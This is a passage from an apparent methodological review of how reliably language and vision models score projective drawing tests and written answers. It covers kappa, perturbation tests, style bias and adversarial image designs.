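PICK locates the house, tree, person and other objects, then divides the drawing into smaller pictures. A language model describes features of each object, such as the size of a tree's crown. PICK then looks up the most similar entry in a table of 4,879 links between drawing signs and mental states, which the researchers compiled from nine books. For example, the table links a neck painted black to anxiety and a house with a peaked roof to feeling trapped. PICK combines the model's own judgment with the matching entry, then adds judgments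 about groups of objects and the whole drawing.

The researchers tested PICK on drawings by children in Turkey, using labels from a checklist of the children's behaviour rather than an analyst's reading of the drawings. On aggression, GPT-4o without PICK classified 91.7% of the children correctly but identified none of the aggressive children. PICK, which used Gemini 2.0 Flash as its language model, had the same accuracy and identified one in four of the aggressive children.

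The published percentages fit a test set of 48 drawings, four of them by aggressive children. They imply these counts for PICK:

| | PICK says aggressive | PICK says not aggressive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Not aggressive | 1 | 43 | 44 |
| Total | 2 | 46 | 48 |

GPT-4o called all 48 children not aggressive and was right about 44. Its observed agreement and its chance agreement were both 44/48, so its kappa is 0. For PICK, chance agreement is

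$$p_e = \frac{4}{48}\times\frac{2}{48} + \frac{44}{48}\times\frac{46}{48} \approx 0.882,$$

so

$$\kappa = \frac{0.917 - 0.882}{1 - 0.882} \approx 0.29.$$

The two systems have the same accuracy but clearly different kappas, and the whole difference depends on one child. If PICK had also missed that child, its kappa would have been about –0.03, which is what happened when the researchers removed the step that considers the whole drawing. A rater who flagged two of the 48 children at random would catch at least one aggressive child about 16% of the time.

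The study's results for anxiety and depression are more informative. The table gives the counts that the published percentages imply.

| Condition | Children who had it | Accuracy of always saying no | GPT-4o: accuracy | GPT-4o: found | PICK: accuracy | PICK: found | PICK: false alarms | PICK: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggression | 4 | 91.7% | 91.7% | 0 | 91.7% | 1 | 1 | 0.29 |
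| Anxiety | 7 | 85.4% | 83.3% | 0 | 72.9% | 5 | 11 | 0.29 |
| Depression | 6 | 87.5% | 87.5% | 0 | 70.8% | 6 | 14 | 0.33 |

On depression, GPT-4o has much higher accuracy than PICK, but it identified none of the six depressed children, while PICK identified all of them. PICK flagged 20 children in total, but flagging 20 at random would catch all six only about once in 300 attempts. Gemini without PICK found one of the six and wrongly flagged 12 others. PICK's result is some evidence that drawings contain information about depression, although neural networks failed on 4,196 drawings by young people. But it rests on six children, and the researchers tested several conditions and versions of the system, which makes a lucky result more likely.

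Accuracy can also understate agreement, as it does in PICK's results on 2,093 drawings by Chinese college students. PICK was right about 84.7% of the test drawings. About 88% of the students had a healthy label, so calling everyone healthy would have been more accurate. But PICK was detecting something that the labels reflect. Its kappa, calculated from the published figures, is about 0.33, compared with about 0.19 for Gemini alone and 0 for a rater who calls everyone healthy.

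It is less clear what PICK detected, because the students' labels mainly followed the HTP's own criteria. Adding the table of signs raised PICK's F1 score for students labelled as having a problem from 30 to 42 out of 100. F1 combines the share of such students that a system finds with the share of its flags that are correct. A table of stock signs would probably help a model reproduce labels based on similar signs, even if the signs reveal nothing about the students. It would therefore be useful to know how well the table predicts the labels without a language model's judgment.

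### A story test led by a robot

*Robot-Led Vision Language Model Wellbeing Assessment of Children* (Abbasi, Dogan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap between overall agreement and agreement on the cases that matter. A small robot showed 36 children three pictures from the Children's Apperception Test, a projective test in which children tell stories about pictures. A psychologist and a language model that accepts images then each marked which items in the test's manual, such as leaving out a figure that is in the picture, applied to each child's story.

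The researchers report that the model agreed with the psychologist about 82% of the time overall, but only 13 to 15% of the time on cases where an item applied. Kappa was 0.20 to 0.22. The ranges cover four versions of the prompt, which gave the model the child's age, gender, both or neither.

The study's breakdown of errors by gender gives a somewhat different picture. Adding up the boys and girls for the variant with neither age nor gender produces these counts:

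| | Psychologist: applies | Psychologist: does not apply |
|---|---|---|
| Model: applies | 71 | 230 |
| Model: does not apply | 187 | 5,588 |

On these counts, raw agreement is 93%, not 82%, and the model found 28% of the items that the psychologist had marked. The 13% figure comes from dividing by 536 cases, although the psychologist marked only 258 items here. On either agreement figure, the model did worse than a rater who always answered "does not apply", who would agree with the psychologist on 96% of these items. The counts also give a kappa of 0.22, as the researchers reported.

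The four variants agreed with each other (kappas of 0.84 to 0.98) far better than with the psychologist. They were the same model with slightly different prompts and made largely the same mistakes, so their agreement does not show that the assessment was reliable. The manual made little difference in a pilot, where kappa stayed between 0.18 and 0.22 whether the prompt contained the original manual, a simplified one or none. Abbasi and colleagues chose LLaVA 1.6, a small open model, so that the children's data could stay on local computers. Stronger models might do much better.

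Wen and colleagues also rely on agreement between models. In one part of their system, three different models interpret a drawing and a fourth merges their reports, treating points of consensus as reliable. All three interpreted a complete house with a smoking chimney, drawn by a 45-year-old man, as a sign of safety. But Guo and colleagues' 2023 review found smoking chimneys more often in drawings by people with mental disorders. The three models may have agreed only because they had learned the same convention.

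### Baselines that a study should publish

For written interpretations, a study should publish the shuffled-pair average for each analyst, the result of a matching test and the score of one fixed text that fits almost anyone. It should also include an interpretation based only on the person's age and occupation, and a second analyst's interpretation of at least some drawings. For recorded interviews, the equivalent is the model's score from the interviewer's speech alone.

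When the ratings are categories, the full table of counts is the most useful thing to publish, because readers can use it to calculate accuracy, kappa and the share of positive cases that the system found. The study should also state how well a rater would do by always choosing the most common label. If the system learned from expert labels, the researchers can also scramble its inputs and train it again. In *How to predict creativity ratings from written narratives* (2026), scrambling the story measurements reduced the correlation with human creativity ratings to about zero, which is good evidence that the original correlation did not come from overfitting.

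A human score on the same material shows how much room for improvement remains. In *How Reliable Is Automatic Emotion Classification in Children's Drawings?* (2026), five people labeled the emotion in each of 818 drawings. Their majority vote matched the existing labels with an average F1 of 0.96 across the four emotions, compared with 0.77 for the best model. The annotators often disagreed about fear (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.42), so comparing the model with just one of them would have understated the human standard.

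Most of these baselines require little extra work. Wen and colleagues already have vectors for the model's 307 interpretations and for the analysts', so they could calculate the shuffled-pair average and run the matching test without using Qwen-VL-Plus to interpret any more drawings.

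## Whether scores follow the construct when a written answer is changed

A model can beat all of these baselines and still rely on a surface cue, because cues such as length also differ between answers. To find out which features a rater uses, researchers have to change an answer and have it scored again.

### Invariance and sensitivity

The two halves of a perturbation test are invariance, a score that stays the same when only irrelevant features change, and sensitivity, a score that changes when the construct does. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, define each half as a probability:

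$$S = \Pr[J(x) = J(Tx)] \ \text{ for irrelevant edits,}$$

$$R = \Pr[J(x) \neq J(Tx)] \ \text{ for edits that change the right verdict.}$$

Here $x$ is an answer, $Tx$ is the edited answer and $J$ is the rater's verdict.

A study has to report $S$ and $R$ separately, because a useless rater can score perfectly on one of them. A program that gave every spacewalk explanation a 1 would have perfect invariance ($S = 1$), since bad grammar would never lower its scores, but mistakes in the physics wouldn't lower them either ($R = 0$). A rater that changed its verdict after every edit would have $R = 1$ and $S = 0$. Averaging $S$ and $R$ would give both raters 0.5, which can look acceptable.

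Whether an edit should affect the score depends on the construct. Correcting the grammar of a physics explanation should not change its score, but the same correction should raise the score in an English exam. The size of an edit also doesn't determine whether the score should change, because adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning and a complete rewrite can preserve it.

According to Chen and colleagues, research on language models as raters has concentrated on invariance, meaning whether verdicts stay the same after an irrelevant edit. They tested both invariance and whether verdicts change after a relevant edit, using seven models that judged whether a scientific claim went further than its evidence. Some relevant edits widened the claim, for example from one basin to all basins. Others made it more confident, for example by deleting "may". The irrelevant edits changed formatting,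 word order or formality. Three people read each pair of sentences without knowing which one had been edited, and an edit counted as changing the right verdict only if most of them thought it did. A model making this decision might have made the same mistakes as the models being tested.

The researchers compared the models at settings where each had an invariance of at least 0.90. On average, $S$ was 0.945 and $R$ was 0.319, so the models changed their verdicts after only about a third of the edits that should have changed them. Anyone who measured only invariance would have missed this and judged the models excellent raters. Deleting a hedge changed the verdict 21% of the time, and extending a claim to a new field changed it about 45% of the time. The researchers used a cut-off to turn the models' graded scores into verdicts, so some edits may have shifted a score without changing the verdict.

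### Edits that change more than intended

Irrelevant edits are surprisingly hard to make. When Chen and colleagues had a model pad sentences with filler, it added phrases such as "as is well known", which make a new claim. Human readers judged that about two thirds of a first batch of 46 padded sentences no longer claimed the same thing as the originals. A filter that blocked such phrases reduced this to 11%, but the readers still disagreed too often about padding, so the researchers left it out of their results.

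In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen 2.5-72B to mark short science answers, then altered the answers automatically. Paraphrasing had almost no effect on the model's agreement with the human labels. Replacing words with synonyms reduced agreement more than any other change, including typing errors. But when the researchers examined two of the answers that the model had wrongly failed, they found that the replacements had altered the meaning or broken the grammar. For example, a thesaurus may list "weight" as a synonym for "mass", and a physics teacher would be right to mark the new answer down. A drop in score after an automatic edit is therefore weak evidence of a fault in the model unless someone has checked the edited answers.

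### Altered answers to a situational judgment test

Walsh and Ivan tested a much wider range of changes. They made 22 altered versions of a set of 545 answers by 318 students, which covered all 30 questions and the full 1-to-5 score range. They scored each version with their system, which uses GPT-5-series models. The table gives the main results. Cohen's d is the change in the average score divided by the typical spread of scores. Researchers usually call 0.2 a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

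| Change to the answer | Average score | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.11 | – |
| Second copy of the answer added | 2.82 | –0.24 |
| Sentence naming the skill being tested added | 3.09 | –0.01 |
| Sentence restating the scenario added | 3.12 | 0.01 |
| Stock sentence added | 3.28 | 0.16 |
| 30% of characters wrong | 2.98 | –0.11 |
| 40% of characters wrong | 2.24 | –0.70 |
| Rewritten at a third-grade reading level | 2.89 | –0.19 |
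| Rewritten at a first-year college level | 3.22 | 0.10 |
| Moved to another question on the same skill | 2.38 | –0.62 |
| Moved to a question on a different skill | 1.69 | –1.33 |

Padding the answers by restating the scenario made them 77% longer but left the scorer's average score almost unchanged. Padding had inflated the scores given by many older programs.

The model could also score answers with spelling errors that many people could not read through. The researchers replaced, deleted and inserted letters at random. At an error rate of 30%, "results indicate" became "esflts indicape". Scores dropped sharply only at error rates of 40% and above, when the answers were becoming random strings.

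Walsh and Ivan had GPT-5 mini rewrite every answer with shorter or longer words and sentences to vary the sophistication of the writing. One answer about Kendra and Alex originally spoke of "outlining a rough timeline", while the simplified version said that they could "make a simple plan with dates". Both versions scored 4.6. Across all the answers, average scores mostly rose with complexity, but only slightly, from 2.89 for the simplest versions to 3.22 for the most complex. The simplest versions may have scored lowest because they lost content, since they averaged 42 words and the originals 54. Lost content is less likely to explain the rest of the trend, because the other rewritten versions were all about 47 to 49 words long and their average score still rose from 3.00 to 3.22 as the language became more complex. Sophisticated writing seems to raise the score a little, though far less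 than it would with an essay-scoring program.

In the stock sentence, the writer promised to handle the situation in a "respectful, non-confrontational, and non-judgmental" way. Adding it raised the average score by only 0.17 points. But the spread of scores shrank from 1.17 to 1.02, compared with about 1.15 for the two harmless sentences, so weak answers probably gained more. A student with little to say might therefore gain more than 0.17 points by memorising such a sentence. Walsh and Ivan point out that the sentence contains some relevant content, so a small rise may be fair. Human ratings of the altered answers could have helped settle this, but the study used only the automated scorer.

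Average scores are also a weaker test of invariance than $S$. If half the answers gained half a point and the rest lost half a point, the average would stay the same even though every score had changed. Walsh and Ivan do not report how often individual scores changed.

To test sensitivity, the researchers paired students' answers with questions the students had not been answering. When the new question concerned a different skill, 35% of the answers got the lowest possible score, compared with 4% originally. When it concerned the same skill, the average score dropped by 0.73 points. The second result is more informative because the scorer looks for the same features in all answers about collaboration. A program that merely searched for cooperative phrases would have given a moved answer much the same score as before.

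A harder test than moving a whole answer would be to reverse the behaviour with a small edit. Suppose a student writes that Kendra should ask the group for its views before she sets the deadlines, and an experimenter changes "before" to "after". This one-word change removes most of the collaboration. Chen and colleagues found that models often missed changes of about this size, so a scorer that penalises irrelevant answers might still miss this one.

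Both researchers work for the company that gives the test, so they have an interest in a favourable result. They did report the scorer's weakness with stock sentences, and they warn that less capable models might not do as well. Still, the results cover only one company's scorer on one company's test, and an independent team might have chosen harsher edits.

### Clumsy language in the physics explanations

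The evidence from the spacewalk explanations is less favourable. Feser and Tschisgale compared the explanations that each system scored too low with those it scored correctly. They adjusted for the expert's physics score, because an explanation that deserves a 0 can't be scored too low and one that deserves a 2 can't be scored too high. Weaker language was linked to underscoring in all eleven systems, and the link was statistically significant in five. For GPT-4.1, each point lost on language went with 2.4 times the odds of underscoring (p = 0.007). For GPT-5-mini, the odds were 2.3 times as high, but the result fell just short of significance (p = 0.053).

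To illustrate the size of this effect, suppose GPT-4.1 scores 25 well-written explanations too low for every 100 it scores correctly. Among explanations one point lower on language, it would score about 60 too low for every 100 it scores correctly, and among those two points lower, about 150.

Both models had this problem even though their prompt included an instruction that linguistic quality must play no role. GPT-5-mini had it despite having the highest agreement of the eleven systems, with a weighted kappa of 0.68.

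This is an association, because the researchers did not change anyone's language. Pupils who wrote less clearly may have differed in other ways, including in their physics, even when they deserved the same score. On a three-point scale, two explanations can both deserve a 1 when one is nearly right and the other is barely better than wrong. Since better physics tended to go with better language, the weaker explanations at that score were probably also worse written. A strict rater that ignored language would mark more of these down to 0, and the analysis would still show a link with language. GPT-4.1 was a strict rater, so this could account for part of its result.

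Feser and Tschisgale also report that science teachers in earlier studies showed a similar bias, judging what pupils understood partly by how well they wrote. They suggest that the difficulty lies in the task, since a reader can find out what a pupil understands only through the pupil's words. If a pupil writes "then it go through helmets", the rater has to work out that "it" means the sound. A generous rater will do so, but a stricter one may decide that the pupil has not said what passes through the helmets.

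The similarity makes human checking less reassuring. A teacher who reviews a model's scores will catch its mistakes only where her own judgment is better, and both may underrate the same pupils. The similarity also affects what agreement would mean, because a shared bias could have raised it if the researchers had compared the models with ordinary teachers. The experts in this study had trained with separate scoring schemes for physics and language.

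### Experiments that change only the style

Feser and Tschisgale call for experiments that change the language and keep the physics constant. A fuller design would vary both. An experimenter could write each explanation in four versions, with correct or incorrect physics and fluent or clumsy language, and average a model's scores for each version. With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

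| | Correct physics | Incorrect physics |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent language | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Clumsy language | 1.4 | 0.2 |

Correcting the physics raises the score by 1.4 points in fluent explanations and 1.2 in clumsy ones, or 1.3 on average. Improving the language raises it by 0.4 points when the physics is correct and 0.2 when it is wrong, or 0.3 on average. A perfect rater would raise the score by 2 points for correcting the physics and 0 for improving the language. This imaginary model's scores depend mostly on the physics, but also on the language.

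Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, ran the language half of such an experiment. They wrote 60 good answers, split equally between mathematics, programming and short argumentative essays, and rewrote each one with grammar errors, in informal language and in phrasing typical of non-native speakers. Two models graded everything from 1 to 10, with instructions not to penalise grammar, style or informal language. The table shows how much the essays' average scores changed.

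| Change to the essays | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | –1.90 | –1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | –1.35 | –0.90 |
| Grammar errors | –0.60 | –0.30 |

The changes had little effect on the mathematics and programming scores. Only one of the 12 comparisons was statistically significant, a loss of 0.40 points for non-native phrasing in mathematics. Jadhav and colleagues conclude that the bias grows as the task becomes more subjective. A model can check that $x = 4$ is right however casually the student writes it, but style can more easily affect the score when the model has to judge an argument.

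This explanation is plausible, but the mathematics result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers tested only invariance. All the answers were good, and both models gave most of the mathematics answers nearly full marks. The models' scores barely correlated with the human scores (0.00 for Llama and –0.04 for Qwen). A program that gave every mathematics answer a 10 would have seemed perfectly fair. The study would have needed wrong answers written in fluent language to show that the models were grading the mathematics.

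The essay results have a different weakness. The researchers intended the rewritten essays to make the same arguments as the originals, but they did not ask independent readers to confirm this. Turning a careful argument into slang can easily remove a qualification or blur a distinction, so some of the lost marks may have been deserved. Such changes are less likely to explain the whole loss of nearly two points out of ten, especially since the models had explicit instructions to ignore informal language.

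### How models and humans weight the features of an essay

Other researchers have left essays unaltered and compared which features go with high scores from models and from people. In the newest and largest comparison, *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, Rangel and Davalos (2026) had 18 models whose weights anyone can download score 1,000 essays by American pupils in grades 6 to 10. Human scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with essay length, while the median for the models was 0.42 and no model exceeded 0.51. This complicates the idea that automated raters simply reward length. On a six-point scale, the median model gave the shortest fifth of the essays scores about half a point higher than the human raters did, and gave the longest fifth scores about 0.8 points lower.

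The best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, reached a weighted kappa of 0.60 with the human raters. Rangel and Davalos compared this with a formula based only on word count, whose cut-offs they set using 100 human-scored essays. The formula reached 0.69, higher than any open-weight model. When they combined length with the scores of the three best models, agreement rose to 0.76, about the same as agreement between two human raters (0.745).

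The word counter agreed with the human raters more closely than GLM-5.2 did, so agreement alone is not a measure of understanding. Rangel and Davalos suggest that models which depend less on length may be closer to what the scoring rules describe. The models agreed best with the human raters on the essay topics where human scores depended least on length. When the researchers controlled for length, the typical model's correlation with human scores fell from 0.53 to 0.36, so the models' scores also contained information that length did not.

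But the human preference for long essays may be justified. A pupil who develops an argument with evidence and examples will usually write more, so the raters may be rewarding development, and the models may be giving it too little credit. The human readers in the Educational Testing Service's experiment gave padded essays much lower scores than e-rater did, which suggests that trained raters don't simply count words. An experimenter could test the two explanations by adding empty sentences to some essays and evidence to others. Raters who gave higher scores to the essays with empty sentences would be relying on length itself. If human scores rose only when evidence was added, and the models' scores did not, the models would be missing part of the construct.

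Several other studies have found a similar difference. *How Far Can Sub-3B Open Language Models Go in Zero-Shot Essay Scoring* (2026) reports that small models' scores also fell relative to human scores as essays got longer, in 11 of 12 combinations of model and prompting method. *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* (Mathew, Taher and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of GPT and Llama models and a reading of the essays on which the models differed most from human raters. The models gave too much credit to short essays that addressed the question but barely developed an answer, and took marks off well-argued essays for small errors that the human raters overlooked. Every essay with the highest human score contained at least one error that an automatic checker could find, most often in spelling.

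Kucia and colleagues measured this strictness trait by trait. On essays by English learners, Llama 3.1 70B scored cohesion only 0.12 points lower than the human raters did on a five-point scale, but it scored grammar and spelling conventions more than a full point lower. The study also found that length correlated more strongly with human scores (0.71) than with the model's (0.47) in a collection of American pupils' essays, but less strongly in the English learners' essays (0.18 for the human raters and 0.33 for the model).

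*Divergent Preferences Between Human Raters and Large Language Models* compares how a Qwen model and human raters weighted 16 features of 505 English essays by Chinese high-school students. The overall scores were highly consistent, even though each side gave weight to things that the other mostly ignored. The model gave more weight to accurate grammar, sophisticated vocabulary and complex sentences. The human raters tolerated minor errors and cared more about content and about how the essay looked on the page. Neat presentation is a surface cue too, unless the test is meant to measure it.

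These are correlations on ordinary essays, where features overlap, so they can't show what would happen if one feature changed alone. Most of the models are also weaker than the best now available. Rangel and Davalos did test Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 of their essays. The models reached weighted kappas of 0.75 and 0.73, about as high as a second human rater's, though with so few essays Fable's true figure could be anywhere from 0.59 to 0.85. The analysis of length covers only the open-weight models, so it is unclear whether the Claude models agreed better with human raters because they judged the arguments better or because they gave length more weight, as human raters do.

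### Why the results differ

Walsh and Ivan found a scorer that largely ignored the quality of the writing, while Feser and Tschisgale and Jadhav and colleagues found scorers whose results depended on it. One likely reason is that the studies varied different things. Walsh and Ivan's simplified answers, written by a language model, used short words and sentences but were clear, and their misspelt answers were clear apart from the spelling. The ninth-graders' weaker explanations often used imprecise words and connected ideas loosely. A scorer could ignore both misspelling and plain style and still underrate a pupil whose meaning is hard to work out. About 80% of Walsh and Ivan's students were native speakers of English or equally fluent, so probably few of the original answers were hard to understand.

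The evidence on non-native writers is mixed even for a single type of task. Feser and Tschisgale cite *Is GPT-4 fair?* (Rodrigues and colleagues, 2025), which found that the model scored the content of short answers equally accurately for native and non-native speakers.

Instructions can't explain much of the difference, because the prompts in both of the less favourable studies included an instruction to ignore language. The definition of the construct may matter more. Walsh and Ivan's scorer checks for particular behaviours, which a student can describe in very simple words. An essay grader has to judge the quality of an argument, which is much harder to separate from how the writer expresses it.

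Stronger models probably help with some of these problems, but they don't seem to solve all of them. Walsh and Ivan cite earlier work in which more capable models handled typing errors better, and the two models that penalised informal essays most heavily are older and weaker than theirs. However, the link between language and underscoring was nearly as strong for GPT-5-mini as for GPT-4.1. Rangel and Davalos's larger open-weight models did not reliably agree better with human raters, and the newest version in a model family was sometimes worse than the one before.

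The design of the scorer may be the most important difference. When a model gives a single score, anything in the answer that influences the model can affect the result. In Walsh and Ivan's system, the language model only identifies features, and a regression weights them. The features are meant to capture personal and professional skills, with no credit for length or polish. Length and polish can therefore affect the score mainly by causing the model to find a behaviour that isn't there or miss one that is. Developers can also inspect the features and their weights, which makes an irrelevant influence easier to find.

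With this design, the scorer can give credit only for features its designers thought to list, so a student who resolves the conflict between Kendra and Alex in an original way might score poorly. Unclear writing also remains a problem, because a model that can't identify what "it" refers to may miss a listed feature.

None of these studies ran both designs on the same answers with the same model, so we can't tell how much of Walsh and Ivan's result comes from the design rather than the model or the task. The spacewalk explanations would suit such a comparison. A model could check separately whether a pupil says that space contains no air and that sound passes through the touching helmets, and a fixed rule could then convert the results into a score of 0, 1 or 2. If answers in weak language were still underscored, separating the checks from the scoring would not be enough to prevent it.

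## Drawings built to separate the cue from the meaning

Researchers can run perturbation tests on drawings as well as on written answers. The most informative tests use adversarial drawings, in which a surface cue suggests the wrong reading. No published study appears to have used such drawings with a projective test. The closest evidence comes from photographs, logos and medical scans.

Adversarial drawings could distinguish three kinds of rater. A cue-reader connects a detail with its stock meaning and ignores everything else. A convention-reader applies all the rules of an interpretive school, including the exceptions. A rater who understands the construct can tell whether the person is anxious or insecure, and recognises when a drawing doesn't give enough evidence to decide.

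### Signs out of context and themes without signs

PICK's table of drawing signs links a neck painted black to anxiety. If someone drew a person standing in snow, wearing mittens and a black scarf, a cue-reader would still report anxiety. A convention-reader would not, provided the school's rules allow for clothing, and a rater who grasps the construct would look for other evidence. *Reasoning Like Experts* acknowledges that the meaning of such details depends heavily on context. PICK keeps neighbouring objects in view when it examines a house, tree or person, but nobody has tested whether a black scarf would lead it to report anxiety.

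The reverse test keeps the theme but removes the sign, for example by showing a person with an ordinary neck crouching under a table during a thunderstorm. A cue-reader would find nothing to report, while a convention-reader should recognise the fear. A rater who grasps the construct would recognise it too, but might not attribute it to the person who made the drawing, since calm people also draw frightening scenes. The Rorschach model similarly recognised a theme in words when it identified damage in both spoiled lettuce and a smashed bug, though nobody had designed those responses to mislead it.

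In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) created medical images in which a detail conflicts with its surroundings, by replacing the tumour in one type of brain scan with the same tumour as it appears in another type. A model should notice the mismatch if it examines the tumour, but will name the scan type that the surrounding tissue suggests if it goes by the overall look. Averaged over these scans and four sets of everyday images, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 78.3% on the originals to 46.7% on the altered versions. The prompts mentioned what is usually true, which made the task harder. Cropped and enlarged views helped GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, but several open models gained little or did worse.

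In these scans, the surroundings can hide the detail. A model could therefore fail on the scarf drawing by ignoring the snow, and on another by missing one disturbing detail because the drawing looks cheerful overall. A good set of adversarial drawings would include both kinds of drawing.

### Familiar objects with one part changed

In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025), five leading models of the time made no mistakes on ordinary pictures of familiar subjects. Their average accuracy was 17% on altered pictures, such as a chicken with a third leg or an Adidas logo with a fourth stripe. About three quarters of their answers to these altered pictures matched what is normally true of the subject.

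Newer models still have this problem. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, on 554 pairs of pictures. One picture in each pair was normal, and the other showed something with an unusual number of some part, such as a rabbit with four ears. The models' average accuracy fell from 91.6% on normal pictures to 49.5% on altered ones, while people's fell only from 98.9% to 97.5%. In 77% of their errors on altered pictures, the models gave the usual number. Accuracy on normal pictures was a poor guide to whether a model would notice the change. Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on normal pictures (96.9%) but scored only 47.5% on altered ones, well below the open model Gemma-4-31B (64.6%).

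The models overlooked missing parts much more often than added ones. The models gave the usual number 64 to 67% of the time when researchers had removed a part, compared with 22 to 36% when researchers had added one. This matters for the HTP because analysts look closely for omissions, such as a house without a door or a hand without fingers. A cue-reader that recognises a house may report the door it expects. A convention-reader would notice the missing door and interpret it as defensiveness. A rater who grasps the construct would also notice, but would want evidence that the omission reflects anything about this person.

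These figures may overstate the problem for the best current systems. Neither Sonnet 5 nor GPT-5.6 Luna is among the strongest models, and the main tests ran with reasoning switched off. But switching it on for four open models raised accuracy on altered pictures by only about four points. Drawings may also produce different results from realistic pictures. *Reasoning Like Experts* points out that models learn mostly from natural images, whereas sketches contain less detail and little colour or texture. A model's expectations might be weaker for a drawn house than for a photographed one, or the drawn house might be harder to make out.

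### Words that contradict the picture

Suppose a client writes "my happy home" above a house with a collapsed roof. A cue-reader might report happiness, because the words are the easiest part to interpret. A convention-reader would weigh the words against the roof and might treat the contradiction as a sign. A rater who understands the construct would want to know whether the client was joking.

Two studies give some reason to expect models to favour the words. In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) found that ten models relied too heavily on text when it contradicted an image. The text accompanied the image, as an examiner's notes would. When Vo and colleagues instead put "Adidas" or another familiar name inside an altered picture, counting accuracy fell by a further 2 to 6 points.

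*SCAM* (2025) tested images of objects that also contained a misleading word. The word caused wrong answers on nearly three images in ten among models that match images to labels and were over 90% accurate without it. These models are simpler than the ones that write HTP interpretations, so the figure is only a rough guide to how often a word would mislead the latter.

A model may also read the words without registering how they look. In *Reading ≠ Seeing*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that 15 models read text in images almost perfectly but were poor at recognising font style. If the same is true of handwriting, a model could report "my happy home" correctly and miss that the client wrote it in tiny, shaky letters. An HTP analyst would probably consider the handwriting as important as the words. Researchers could test this by changing only the handwriting.

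### Blank, swapped and incomplete drawings

The simplest test replaces the drawing with a blank sheet. A cue-reader that takes its cues from the prompt might still describe a house, a tree and a person. A convention-reader should report that the sheet is empty, although some schools of interpretation might find meaning in a client's refusal to draw. A rater who grasps the construct would say there is no basis for judging the person's state.

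In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) went further by putting 200 questions about non-existent images to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. Adding the kind of instructions evaluators often use raised the rate to 90–100% for most models. More than half of the medical images Gemini 3 Pro invented showed disease. If a model used for psychological assessment has a similar tendency, it could report serious distress when an image fails to upload.

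In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), Ahmed, Miah and colleagues tested models with blank and swapped images. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model from the same family as Qwen-VL-Plus, answered as if it had the right image for 74% of blank images, 38% of wrong images of the same kind and 24% of wrong images of another kind. The automatic judge overcounted such answers, so the true rates are probably lower. Larger models in the family did better, but the 72-billion-parameter version still made this mistake on 28% of the blank and wrong images combined.

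After Ahmed and colleagues trained the small model only on questions with the correct images, its combined error rate on a development set rose from 45% to 96%. Adding blank and wrong images to the training data, with refusal as the correct answer, lowered the rate to 6%, but the model then refused 22% of valid questions. An HTP model trained only on genuine drawings paired with analysts' interpretations might likewise learn to interpret whatever it receives.

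A swapped HTP drawing needs a different standard. In Ahmed and colleagues' test, the question could reveal the mismatch, for instance by asking about a lesion when the image showed something unrelated. An HTP prompt only requests an interpretation, so neither a model nor an analyst could know that the drawing came from another client. But the report should still change when the drawing does. If researchers swap only the drawing and keep the client's age and occupation the same, any conclusions that never change probably come from those details or from stock phrases.

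The closest test on projective drawings used incomplete data about tree drawings. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Graph learning based suicidal ideation detection via tree-drawing test*, collected trees drawn by 806 Chinese pupils, who also filled in a questionnaire about suicidal thoughts. People marked which of 98 features each tree had, and a neural network used a graph linking trees to features. With all the links in place, the network identified 10 of the 19 pupils in the test group who had scored high on the questionnaire, and wrongly flagged 28 of the other 142. The researchers then deleted 10 to 50% of the links at random. Performance declined gradually, and the drop was clear when fewer than 80% of the links remained.

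They interpret this as stability, but a system that ignored the drawings would be even more stable. The experiment also deleted entries from a data structure, so no rater had to interpret a half-finished tree. Removing whole groups of features gave a more relevant result. Without leaves, fruit and flowers, the share of low-scoring pupils that the system wrongly flagged rose from 20% to 44%, so this group mattered to its decisions. Erasing the leaves from the drawings themselves would show whether a language model also depends on them.

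Wen and colleagues acknowledge that Qwen-VL-Plus performed poorly on extremely abstract or highly artistic drawings, but give no scores for them. A model that relied on cues would be expected to struggle with such drawings because they contain few recognisable stock signs. The model may also have failed to recognise the objects, or the analysts may have found the same drawings difficult. Asking the model to list what it sees in the drawings before interpreting them would help separate these explanations.

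### A complete design

The following design uses invented numbers and the stock rule that a small house means insecurity. An artist draws 30 scenes in four versions each, which makes 120 drawings. Three analysts from one interpretive school check that the school's rules prescribe the intended reading of each drawing, and the researchers replace any drawing on which the analysts disagree. Eight other analysts from the school then rate insecurity from 0 to 10. Each analyst sees only one version of each scene, so every drawing gets two ratings. The model rates all 120 drawings, each in a separate conversation.

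The table gives the predicted average scores. The "mixed rater" relies partly on the size of the house and partly on the school's full rules.

| Drawing | Cue-reader | Convention-reader | Mixed rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small house alone on the page | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Small house far down a road | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Large house with barred windows and three locks | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Large house with an open door | 2 | 2 | 2 |

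All three raters agree perfectly on the first and last drawings, so only the middle two can tell them apart.

The effect of the sign is the average score for small houses minus the average for large ones. It is 6 points for the cue-reader, 0 for the convention-reader and 3 for the mixed rater. The effect of the prescribed meaning is the average for the first and third drawings minus the average for the other two. It is 0, 6 and 3 points for the same three raters. If an effect varies between scenes with a standard deviation of 3 points, 30 scenes would be enough to estimate its average to within about 1.1 points either way, which is precise enough to tell these raters apart.

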